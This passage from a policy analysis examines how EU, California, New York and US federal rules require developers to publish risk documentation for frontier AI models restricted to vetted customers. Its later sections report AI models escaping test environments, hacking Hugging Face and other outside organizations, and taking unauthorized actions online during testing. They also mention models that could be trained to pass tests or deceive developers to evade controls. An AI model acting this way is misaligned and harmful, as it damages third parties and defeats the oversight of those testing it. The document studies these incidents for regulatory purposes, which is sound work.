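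The AI Office cannot freely publish the reports itself, because Article 78 of the Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets, investigations, and public and national security interests (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 78*). According to Oxford Law Blogs (2025), the rule favors companies because they can claim trade secrecy with little evidence, while regulators must meet an undefined standard of strict necessity.

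That criticism is strongest for commercial information. If a model can write cyberattacks, regulators have good reasons to keep parts of its file secret, whatever the company wants. Article 78 also restricts what authorities do with documents and does not stop a developer from publishing its own, including a system card.

Confidential filing helps public readers in one way, because the AI Office can compare a published summary with the unredacted report and notice if the summary is misleading. For example, it might have objected when Anthropic publicly reported a research speedup of less than twofold but privately considered a higher figure plausible. METR told the public what it found, but the Code does not require the AI Office to do the same.

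### How the rules applied to Claude Mythos

According to RTÉ's *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says*, the Commission said on April 17, ten days after Mythos Preview launched, that Anthropic's cybersecurity models were not yet available in the EU and that the two sides were discussing them. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier noted that Anthropic had committed to the Code and said this required the company to assess and reduce risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe".

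Regnier was describing the Code. His statement would be too broad as a description of the Act, which covers models that developers place on the Union market, because the Commission had just explained that the cybersecurity models were not available there. It is easier to defend as a description of the Code, whose signatories must take into account the models they are developing or using as well as those they sell, and must assess risks throughout a model's life. Developers often do not know during development whether they will offer a model in Europe.

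The duty to assess a model's risks is separate from the duty to report them. Under the Code, the Model Report is due only when the signatory places the model on the market. So in April, Anthropic could plausibly have been required to assess Mythos Preview's risks but not to send the AI Office a report on them.

Keeping the model out of Europe probably kept it outside the Act, which would otherwise have required a report. European software was still at risk, since attackers anywhere could use stolen access or a similar model. The Act thus gave European officials little help when they most wanted information, and they learned more from the system card that Anthropic published voluntarily than the Act entitled them to know.

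If Anthropic allowed engineers at an American partner's European office to use Mythos Preview, it may already have been supplying the model for use in the Union. The Commission's statement suggests that it did not think this was happening.

Project Glasswing's expansion greatly strengthened the case that the Act covered Mythos Preview. Anthropic added roughly 150 organizations in over fifteen countries, very likely including at least one in the EU. A single EU organization using the model for its own security work would have been enough to place it on the Union market and make the Model Report due. The Commission would not have needed to show that the model was "public" in any sense.

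Access for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would be harder to classify. If ENISA only evaluated the model, Anthropic could argue that this was testing before launch and not commercial supply. If ENISA regularly used the model to protect EU institutions, this would look much more like supplying a customer, even without payment. European officials could therefore have direct access to a restricted model without necessarily being entitled to its Model Report.

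### Enforcement since August 2026

Developers already had duties under the Act in April, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026, so it could not have punished Anthropic even if the Act had clearly applied. The Commission can now demand information, test models itself, and order a developer to add safeguards or withdraw a model from the market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

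The power to test models is especially useful for restricted ones. A regulator can buy access to a publicly offered model like any other customer, but it may need legal authority to get access to a model whose developer chooses its customers. The Commission now has that authority, but only over models that the Act covers, so a developer that actually keeps a model out of the EU can still refuse.

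Signing the Code does not guarantee protection from enforcement. The Commission has promised to focus on whether signatories follow it, and may reduce fines for companies that do. But the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, and the law firm Slaughter and May doubts that signatories can be confident of a defense if something goes badly wrong.

The first major cases may concern testing. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked outside systems. In October, The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) had reported that some lawyers thought the Act's research exemption covered such tests.

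The lawyers' argument is strongest for a model that its developer had not yet placed on the market, since Article 2(8) excludes testing before that point from the Act. It is weaker for a model already on sale in Europe. Under the Commission's guidelines, a new version built from the same original training run is still the same model, so testing that version would not count as testing before market placement. A ruling would also affect restricted models, because it would help determine when a developer's duties begin.

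The Act and the Code require developers to report serious incidents to the AI Office but not to the public, so the public still depends on voluntary disclosure. Europeans learned of the incidents in the planned investigations because the companies chose to disclose them.

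## How California, New York and the US federal government treat restricted models

Anthropic probably kept Claude Mythos Preview outside the EU AI Act in April 2026 by not supplying it in Europe. The same approach would not have avoided SB 53, California's main AI safety law, because its definition of deployment does not depend on where the customer is. SB 53 also requires large developers to tell the public about a frontier model's risks, whereas under the EU Act most of this information goes to regulators. The US federal government examines some models before release under a voluntary arrangement whose terms it has not published.

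### When California law treats a model as deployed

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one.

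AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a database copy of the enacted text, defines deployment, the term that matters most for restricted models. A developer deploys a model when it lets "a third party" use, change or copy the model or build it into other software. Giving access "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" the model does not count as deployment.

A company that passes a developer's vetting and then uses the model for its own work appears to fit this definition, because it is a third party using the model. The definition does not require a minimum number of customers, public access or payment. Lawmakers evidently considered limited sharing, since they exempted one kind of it, and they could have added an exemption for vetted customers.

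Other parts of the law support this reading. The transparency report must list any "generally applicable restrictions or conditions" on the model's use, so lawmakers expected some deployed models to come with limits. They also instructed courts to interpret the law liberally, and said that one of its aims is to alert policymakers and the public to serious risks.

The broad reading of the definition is likely correct but untested, since neither a court nor California's attorney general appears to have ruled publicly on restricted models. A developer could argue that the report is designed for ordinary users, because it must include the languages the model supports and a way to contact the company. Those details matter less if the only users are 50 security teams with their own account managers, but that is a weak reason to depart from a definition that lawmakers wrote out in full.

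### Applying the definition to five cases

The cases below assume that the model's training passed the 10²⁶ threshold. Outsiders often cannot check this because many developers do not publish how much computing power they used.

Giving an unreleased model to an outside safety tester to look for dangerous abilities does not count as deployment, because the main purpose is to evaluate the model. The developer can therefore get outside criticism before it has to publish anything. This exception would stop applying if the tester kept the model afterwards and used it mainly to find flaws in its clients' software.

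Giving a bank's security team paid access to the model is the clearest case of deployment. The main purpose of the access is to secure the bank's software, even if the developer also learns a lot from how the team uses the model. One such customer is enough to require the report.

**A "research preview" customer** is harder to classify because the purpose of the access matters. Suppose 20 companies use a preview for six weeks. If they run tests the developer designed and report the results, the developer has a good argument that they are evaluating the model. If they spend nearly all their time repairing their own code and send in a short comment each week, the developer has probably deployed the model, even if it calls it a preview. The law does not specify whose purpose counts when the developer's and the customer's differ.

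Launch partners used Mythos Preview for several weeks before Anthropic published the system card on April 7. SB 53 required Anthropic to publish a transparency report when the first partner got access if the partners were mainly securing their own software, but not if they were mainly evaluating the model. It isn't clear from public information which they were mainly doing. Still, critics have a stronger case here than in the dispute over Anthropic's own policy, because SB 53 defines "deploy" and the policy does not define "publicly deploy".

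**A permissive variant** needs its own report if it is a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Using little computing power to make the variant doesn't exempt the developer, because the law adds the computing power for later training to that of the original model. The law does not define "substantially modified" but leaves each large developer to explain in its published safety framework how it decides when a change is big enough to require a report.

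GPT-5.6-Cyber shows how much this choice matters. OpenAI made it by retraining GPT-5.6 Sol, and the share of sensitive security requests the model completed rose from 1.5% to 95%. That is a substantial change in ordinary language, but OpenAI rated the overall risk of both models as High. A framework that required a new report only when a model's rating rose would not require one for this variant. A court might still decide that the phrase has a minimum meaning no framework can override.

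Removing a filter is a smaller change than retraining, and the filter may not be part of the model. Taking the cyber filters off Sol barely changed how many sensitive requests it completed, so readers would have learned little about misuse from a new report on that version.

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6-Cyber without a system card but promised one later. If the variant was substantially modified, SB 53 required a transparency report at launch, but a developer can put the required information in any document on its website, not just a system card. OpenAI's launch announcement gave a risk rating and described safeguards, so it may have covered much of what the law requires.

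**Internal use** does not count as deployment, because no third party gets the model. A developer can do this indefinitely without publishing a transparency report, though a large developer must send the state a confidential summary of certain risks.

Giving a federal agency a model such as Claude Gov for its daily work appears to count as deployment under SB 53, since the agency is presumably a third party. But the law does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a federal contract, so a contract that required secrecy could override the duty to publish. The law's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes risks from lawful federal activity, so even without such a contract, the report might leave out the risks from the agency's own use.

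### What developers must write

Every frontier developer must publish seven basic facts in its transparency report:

- the address of its website
- a way for people to contact it
- the model's release date
- the languages it supports
- the kinds of output it produces
- its intended uses
- any general restrictions on its use

Only a "large frontier developer", meaning a developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, must add information about risk. It must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and what else it did to follow its safety framework.

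The revenue test works poorly for restricted models, because a developer with few customers may have little revenue. Suppose a well-funded startup trains a powerful hacking model and sells it to 50 companies for $5 million each. With $250 million in revenue, it would have to publish the basic facts but nothing about how dangerous the model is. In a committee analysis, California State Assembly staff described this lighter duty as one of the final changes to the bill.

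Large developers have several other duties, shown in the table with those that apply to every frontier developer.

| Document | Who must produce it | Who reads it | When it is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic transparency report | Every frontier developer | The public | By deployment |
| Risk summaries in that report | Large developers | The public | By deployment |
| Safety framework | Large developers | The public | Reviewed at least yearly; important changes published within 30 days |
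| Summary of risks from internal use | Large developers | California's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Critical safety incident report | Every frontier developer | California's Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

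The risk summaries need to cover only "catastrophic" risks, meaning foreseeable and material risks that the model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or the model evading its developer's or user's control.

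Under this definition, a model's advice to a human attacker can count as a catastrophic risk if it concerns biological weapons, but a model's role in hacking generally counts only if it carries out the attack largely by itself. AISI's tests suggest that autonomous attacks are a real danger, since Mythos Preview completed a full simulated attack on its own. But a developer could comply with SB 53 without describing how much its model helps skilled criminals who direct each step of an attack. For most restricted cyber models, that misuse is one of the main reasons for vetting customers.

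SB 53 also sets no minimum length or level of detail. A large developer could probably comply in a few pages, with a paragraph or two on each risk and no individual test scores. The law entitles officials to some public account of a restricted model, but not to one as long or detailed as the 244-page card for Mythos Preview.

### Redactions and confidential summaries

A developer may redact a published document when "necessary to protect" its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. It must describe "the character and justification" of each redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

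In the Mythos Preview risk update, Anthropic says it removed some content to protect intellectual property, but it barely describes what is missing. A more informative note might read, "We removed two paragraphs on how often our monitoring missed hidden changes to code, because a customer could use them to avoid detection." Readers would then know that the missing text concerned a weakness in a safeguard.

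SB 53 treats trade secrets and public safety alike as grounds for redaction. It does not require a developer to weigh a trade secret against the public benefit of revealing it, although Anthropic did so for the risk update. No outside reviewer checks the redactions, but the five-year retention rule makes later checks possible. If a developer published a redacted report on April 7, 2026, it would have to keep the original until April 2031, and investigators could demand it in the meantime.

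The summaries of risk from internal use never have to be made public. They go to California's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster-response agency, which may show them only to staff with a specific need to know, and they are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the office must publish a yearly report on safety incidents, with the details combined and made anonymous, but the law requires no such report on the summaries.

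The state could still learn about a restricted model from the summaries before the first customer gets it. Anthropic gave its staff access to Mythos Preview on February 24. If it had assessed the catastrophic risks from its staff's use and filed at the end of each calendar quarter, the state would have received a summary on March 31, a week before the public announcement. That summary would have helped a bank or a foreign regulator only if California had passed on a warning.

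### Penalties and enforcement

Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty under SB 53. A large developer that fails to publish a required document, makes a prohibited false statement or breaks its own safety framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. For comparison, $1 million is 1% of the value of the free usage that Anthropic offered its first Mythos Preview partners. The law does not specify whether, for example, each week of delay would be a separate violation. It sets no penalty for smaller developers.

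Within weeks of SB 53 taking effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, Fortune (2026) reported in February. The group argued that if OpenAI found the rules unclear, it should have clarified them before release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because a developer can largely satisfy the law by choosing its own safety plan and describing it honestly. The attorney general's office said only in general terms that it was committed to enforcing state law.

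A much larger test came in July, when OpenAI models escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the state did not consider the incident serious enough to require a report under SB 53. The law usually requires a developer that loses control of a model to report it only if someone is injured or killed, or if the harm is catastrophic. The Assembly analysis shows that lawmakers deliberately limited some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around controls, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk.

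In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reported that the company wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. Darren Kimura, who runs AI Squared, an AI control company, told him that such rules might be necessary but could also create a "moat" that protects OpenAI from smaller competitors. The same objection would apply to requiring a long system card for every restricted model, but it is much weaker against the basic report that SB 53 already requires of every frontier developer.

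California Attorney General Rob Bonta continued the state's investigation of OpenAI by serving the company with a subpoena in late September, while also monitoring the wider AI industry's compliance with state law (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued OpenAI on November 16. Barmann (2026) reported in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* that the state wants damages and a court order to stop the risky activities. OpenAI responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has found.

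The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. This may be partly because SB 53 provides for a modest fine but not for an order to change how a company tests its models.

The case still bears on risk documentation because the state relies partly on OpenAI's public statements. The state alleges that the company's assurances about monitoring and secure test environments were misleading, and that OpenAI did not follow its internal policies. If a developer publishes a detailed account of its safeguards, investigators can compare that account with its conduct. This makes publication useful to the public, but it also gives developers that are cautious about legal risk a reason to keep the account short.

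The complaint also suggests that confidential disclosure does not guarantee access. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI has yet to answer these allegations in court. But if an attorney general with subpoena power has trouble getting the full record, a legislator or a water company has little chance of getting more than the developer publishes.

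None of these disputes tests whether supplying a vetted customer counts as deployment, because GPT-5.3-Codex was not a restricted model and the Hugging Face attack happened during internal testing. California does not appear to have fined any developer under SB 53.

### New York and other states

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Lawmakers revised it to follow California's SB 53 closely, so developers will probably have to publish risk documentation in New York too, even for models restricted to vetted customers.

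New York and California differ mainly in reporting and enforcement. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours in New York, compared with 15 days in California. New York's fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state is setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. The office could explain how the law applies to research previews and permissive variants without waiting for a lawsuit.

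Illinois has also enacted a law on safety frameworks, transparency and incident reporting for frontier models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard among the three states, which could make it a national standard in practice. That is plausible for published documents, because anyone can read a report that a developer posts for California. It is less likely for confidential filings, because a summary sent to California's emergency office does not automatically reach officials in New York.

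### Federal access before release

Federal policy moved toward early testing after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The Next Web's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* reported that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the government evaluate their models before release. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes voluntary agreements between major developers and CAISI, the federal AI testing center. The agreements focus on national security risks, including hacking and biological threats.

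President Trump expanded this approach on June 2 with Executive Order 14409 (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The order requires agencies to create a classified process for measuring AI models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are skilled enough to be "covered frontier models".

Under the order, a developer can ask the government whether its model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. The government's early access is therefore tied to the restricted release rather than general release. The order applies only to hacking ability, so it would not cover a model that was dangerous only for its knowledge of biology, though CAISI might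 still test it.

Under the order, the Department of Homeland Security must also help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. Developers are unlikely to brief these organizations privately. A new clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. A small hospital may gain more from a working patch than from a system card, but the patch won't help its managers judge how quickly attackers are improving.

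A hypothetical release shows how the order and SB 53 could work together:

1. On July 1, a large developer gives federal testers a covered model. Under SB 53, this is not deployment, because its main purpose is evaluation.
2. On July 31, the developer supplies the model to 50 vetted companies, and its transparency report is due.
3. On September 30, it offers the same model to everyone. It does not need a new report unless it has substantially modified the model.

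Federal officials would see the model 30 days before the public could read its risk report, which would come out 61 days before ordinary customers could use the model. If the developer published the report only at general availability, the public would lose those two months of warning.

Federal secrecy could leave gaps in the state report. If government testers classified their results, the developer could redact them under SB 53 for national security reasons. It would still have to summarize its own assessments and describe the redaction as far as it could. If it had agreed to secrecy in a federal contract, it might argue that the contract overrode the state duty. Outsiders can't judge how likely this is without seeing the federal terms.

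### How much of the federal process is public

The White House reviewed the finished framework with leading AI companies on August 4 but had no plans to publish it, Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Fortune (2026) reported two days later that the public did not know which models the framework covered, what the thresholds were or who the trusted partners were. The White House had still not released the framework by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

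The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) also warned that it might prevent developers from sharing covered models with foreign governments. If it does, public documents will matter more to European regulators, who have already struggled to get information about Mythos Preview.

There are good reasons to classify the tests themselves, since developers who knew the questions could train their models to do well or badly on them, and attackers could learn which methods worked. These reasons do not justify hiding the whole process. Tech Policy Press has suggested keeping the hacking benchmarks classified while publishing a simple screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether they face a review. The government could also name the models it has tested and publish a one-paragraph conclusion on each. When CAISI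 and AISI tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July, they published the model's results on a simulated attack without explaining how to carry one out.

The framework also does not cover every dangerous model. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that it leaves out open models and depends on developers' cooperation. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that it "was never going to be the right tool" for advanced Chinese models such as Kimi K3. Federal officials may therefore know a lot about an American model with 50 customers but have no early access to a comparable model that anyone can soon download.

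Critics also dispute that the arrangement is voluntary. The order states that it does not create a mandatory licensing or approval system. But according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to government-vetted organizations after pressure from the administration. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) cited this case and the government's suspension of Anthropic's Fable as evidence of an involuntary licensing system. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) also called the framework voluntary "in name only".

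The two cases show that the government can restrict a model, but both came before it finished the framework in August. They do not prove that the government would punish a developer for declining to take part. Still, a company that has just seen the government suspend a rival's model has a strong incentive to cooperate.

Government pressure to restrict a model strengthens the case for publishing its risk documentation. If officials impose a restriction using secret criteria, the public can't tell whether the model is exceptionally dangerous or the officials are too cautious, whereas outsiders can at least question a developer's reasons for restricting its own model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) similarly argues that people should not have to accept high-stakes AI on faith in institutions alone. OpenAI's system card for the restricted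 GPT-5.6 preview gave readers some evidence about the model's risks, but it could not explain the government's reasoning.

### Federal proposals and the future of state law

The administration has also tried to limit state regulation. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an order on a national AI policy framework. Bullock (2025) found the order virtually identical in substance to a controversial leaked draft. The order initiated a Commerce Department evaluation of state AI laws, a Federal Trade Commission policy statement and a Justice Department task force to challenge state rules in court (JD Supra, *March 2026*, 2026).

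An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself. To override SB 53, the federal government would have to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute, or persuade Congress to pass a new statute. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts (overrides) it.

Congress has considered firmer rules for frontier systems. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 would introduce transparency requirements, independent audits and security tests, according to Tech Policy Press. The GW Regulatory Studies Center notes that an independent third party would have to carry out the assessment. This would address a weakness in SB 53, which requires developers to disclose how far they involved outside evaluators but doesn't require them to involve any. A separate bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require the Commerce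 Department to notify congressional leaders about serious incidents, though the public might not learn more as a result.

Barmann reported that a comprehensive AI bill backed by OpenAI and Anthropic was still before Congress as of mid-November. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a consensus is emerging among state lawmakers that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks. If federal legislators built on that consensus but left out the transparency report, the public would know how a company planned to assess its models but not what it found about any particular one.

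Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed broader federal rules in November. Leading developers would have to assess their models' risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their companies. The government could block risky training, and a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Making risk assessments mandatory would close an important gap, because they would no longer depend on a company's promises. But developers could meet that requirement by giving their assessments to officials in confidence, without publishing them.

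Amodei's term "commercially released models" might not cover a free preview, which can count as deployment under SB 53. If a federal law used that term and overrode state laws, it could remove the duty to publish during the first weeks of a restricted release, when officials know least about the model.

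## What should trigger a duty to publish

California requires a developer to publish when a third party gets its frontier model, whereas the White House commitments of 2023 applied only to public releases. Lawmakers writing a new law could choose from at least four rules:

1. **General availability:** the developer publishes when any ordinary customer can get the model.
2. **Outside supply:** it publishes when the first customer outside the company gets the model.
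3. **Capability:** it publishes when the model reaches a set level of dangerous ability, even if only its own staff use it.
4. **Regulators only:** it reports to officials in confidence and publishes nothing until general release.

The choice of trigger would have mattered a lot for Claude Mythos Preview. Under a capability rule, Anthropic might have had to publish around February 24, 2026, when its staff got the model. Under an outside-supply rule, it would have had to publish several weeks before April 7, when its launch partners started work. Under the general-availability and regulator-only rules, it would not have had to publish anything in April.

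### Publishing at general availability

Public release is still the usual reference point for when a developer should publish a system card. Seven companies accepted this rule at the White House, though nobody prominent appears to defend it for restricted models. A system card helps people decide how far to trust a product, so it makes sense to publish one when they can buy the product. By then, the developer has also had time to learn from its first customers. Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, described the federal plan as a review of models before they reach the public, although the executive order behind it refers to release to trusted partners.

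Under this rule, people who will never use a hacking model but could be harmed by it would be the last to learn about it. Developers could brief officials privately in the meantime, but that did not work well in April, when some European regulators complained that they lacked information. If a developer never released the model generally, the public would never get a report.

### Publishing at first outside supply

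Supplying a model to a customer creates a contract, an account and a dated record, so a regulator can check when the duty to publish began without judging how dangerous the model is. California's lawmakers chose this trigger. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposed something close to this, requiring developers to publish a system card "at deployment" and update it if they substantially revise the model. The proposal does not define deployment, and the later dispute over "publicly deploy" shows why a law should define the term.

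This rule's main weakness is that it leaves out models a company uses only internally, which may be its most capable ones. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. A law could cover that period with confidential reports, as California's does. This is reasonable for a few months, but less so if a company uses its best model only internally for years.

### Publishing when a model becomes dangerous enough

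A model's capabilities don't change when it is first sold. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) therefore proposes that developers write a risk report whenever they start using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* proposes a report after every significant change in internal use, or every 90 days if that comes sooner. The public would get a high-level summary, while regulators and trusted evaluators would get the details.

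Disclosure that does not depend on a sale also has political support. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation that would make companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models.

The difficulty is that the developer usually measures the danger itself. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, warn that companies could train their models to pass the tests. Loose wording is another problem. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites an allegation that ambiguity in OpenAI's safety framework let the company put deployment first when GPT-5.3-Codex reached OpenAI's High rating.

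Kwon and Casper suggest a law could instead use a mechanical threshold, such as the total computing power a company has used to run the model. This would be harder to manipulate, but it would cover a harmless model in heavy use and miss a dangerous one in light use. Outside testing of borderline models would measure the danger more directly, provided the testers could get access.

### Reporting only to regulators until general release

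A developer should not publish its test questions or the weaknesses in its safeguards, but it can show them to officials. It also has less reason to tone down bad news that customers and rivals will not see. California's lawmakers accepted this reasoning for internal models. According to the California State Assembly analysis, late in the bill's passage they removed risk assessments of internal use from the public disclosure requirements and replaced them with the confidential summaries.

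But if only the government can read the reports, nobody else can tell whether officials are using them well. Americans for Responsible Innovation complained in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Journalists would be even less help without published reports to check.

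Secrecy can also favor large companies. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the big developers had read the unpublished White House framework, while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview.

Confidential reports could reach more officials if states shared them through an existing platform for financial regulators, as Narayan (2026) suggests in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*. That would help an official in Ohio, but not a European central bank or a water company.

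*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) treats publication and confidential checks as complementary. Companies disclose their practices and supporting evidence, and government bodies verify the claims. Using both is more convincing than choosing one, because the public gets a warning and someone with access can check its accuracy.

### Whether fewer customers means less risk

The general-availability and regulator-only rules are both based on the assumption that a model with few customers is less dangerous to the public. This is largely true when the danger is misuse by customers, but much less true when it is theft or harmful actions by the model itself.

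**Misuse** falls sharply if vetting works. Suppose a public model has a million users, one in 10,000 of whom wants to launch an attack, and it helps 1% of those attackers, or one person. A permissive version has 5,000 vetted users and helps every attacker who asks. If vetting cuts the share of attackers to one in 100,000, the expected number helped is 0.05. If vetting makes no difference, the number is 0.5, half the public model's total with 1/200 as many users.

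The number of customers alone is a poor measure of misuse risk. Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, argue that developers should assess what kind of access they give and to what kind of user. They noted that OpenAI's framework at the time mentioned limiting dangerous models to trusted parties but had no criteria for deciding who was trusted.

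The risk that a model's weights will be stolen depends mainly on how well the developer protects the computers that store them. If customers can reach the model only through the developer's servers, a shorter customer list reduces this risk only slightly, by leaving fewer logins to steal. A restricted model may be a more tempting target, because a thief cannot simply buy access. Kwon and Casper make a similar point about valuable internal models, and add that competition pushes companies to deploy quickly instead of investing in slow, expensive security.

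**Harmful actions by the model** can occur without a malicious customer. This risk depends on how much work the model does, which systems it can reach and how closely people monitor it. One company could run thousands of copies. Kwon and Casper point out that a developer's own staff often use versions with fewer safeguards and more access to code and infrastructure. The risk could therefore be greatest before the first sale.

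### Harm during testing

Several incidents in 2026 showed that a model can harm outsiders without any customer using it. OpenAI disclosed in July that models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity on June 27, but staff decided the test did not need to stop. OpenAI had also paused an unreleased model after it escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

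Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test runs and reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that models had entered the systems of three real organizations. It had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The two organizations that Anthropic could initially reach had not noticed the intrusions.

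Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Another of the four involved a research model that the company used only internally. All four happened in the kind of tests that Anthropic regularly runs before release. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions online while the UK's AI Security Institute was testing it. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

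These cases show that a duty that starts at the first sale can start too late, but an earlier system card probably would not have prevented them. Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not shown a risk of such serious misbehavior, so a card based on them would have been too reassuring. Developers also run these tests partly to find out what a model can do, so the model can cause harm before anyone knows it has crossed a capability threshold. These cases better support requiring developers to report incidents from the first day of testing.

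They also show why early reports need updates. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September, it had concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had acted recklessly. It explained that it had limited its first analysis so it could disclose the incidents quickly.

### How developers might respond to each rule

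Under a general-availability rule, a developer can avoid publishing by keeping the model restricted. The developer loses little revenue by doing this if it also sells a similar model to the public. OpenAI could sell GPT-5.6 Sol to everyone and GPT-5.6-Cyber to vetted customers indefinitely without having to publish a report on the cyber variant. Regulator-only reporting creates the same incentive to keep a model restricted, because the public report is still not due until general release.

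An outside-supply rule gives developers a reason to keep models internal, but doing so loses them revenue. If a developer could sell a model to 50 companies for $5 million a year each, every week of delay would cost about $4.8 million in sales. Delaying just to avoid writing a card would rarely be worth it. The incentive to keep a model internal is stronger when the model is more valuable inside the company, for example because it speeds up development of the next one. Kwon and Casper warn that companies may keep their most capable systems internal if oversight concentrates on external deployment.

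A developer could also avoid the duty to publish by calling its customers testers. To prevent this, a law could base the duty on what these customers mainly do with the model, as California's does, and limit how long a test can last.

If the duty to publish depends on a model's capabilities, a developer benefits from not knowing how dangerous its model is. It could run few tests, or use methods too weak to reveal the model's full abilities. Lawmakers could reduce this incentive by presuming that any model trained with enough computing power is dangerous until the developer shows otherwise. The EU already puts the burden of proof on developers this way when deciding which models pose systemic risk.

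A law could make disclosure harder to avoid by combining two triggers. A developer would have to publish when it first supplied a model to anyone outside the company, and report confidentially to regulators earlier if it used a dangerous model internally. Keeping the model internal would then delay only the public report. California's law already works roughly like this, although its confidential reports are only summaries.

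### Gaps in the rules on internal models

Kwon and Casper examined the EU AI Act and its Code of Practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. They found three gaps in how these rules treat internal models. Not all of these gaps affect restricted models that outside customers use.

| Gap | Problem for internal models | Does it affect models with vetted customers? |
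|---|---|---|
| Unclear coverage | The rules may not apply to internal use, or may not define how much use counts | Mostly no, except for "previews" and tests |
| Assessment at fixed points | A company can keep changing a model between reports | Yes |
| Lack of information | Regulators may not know that a model exists | Partly |

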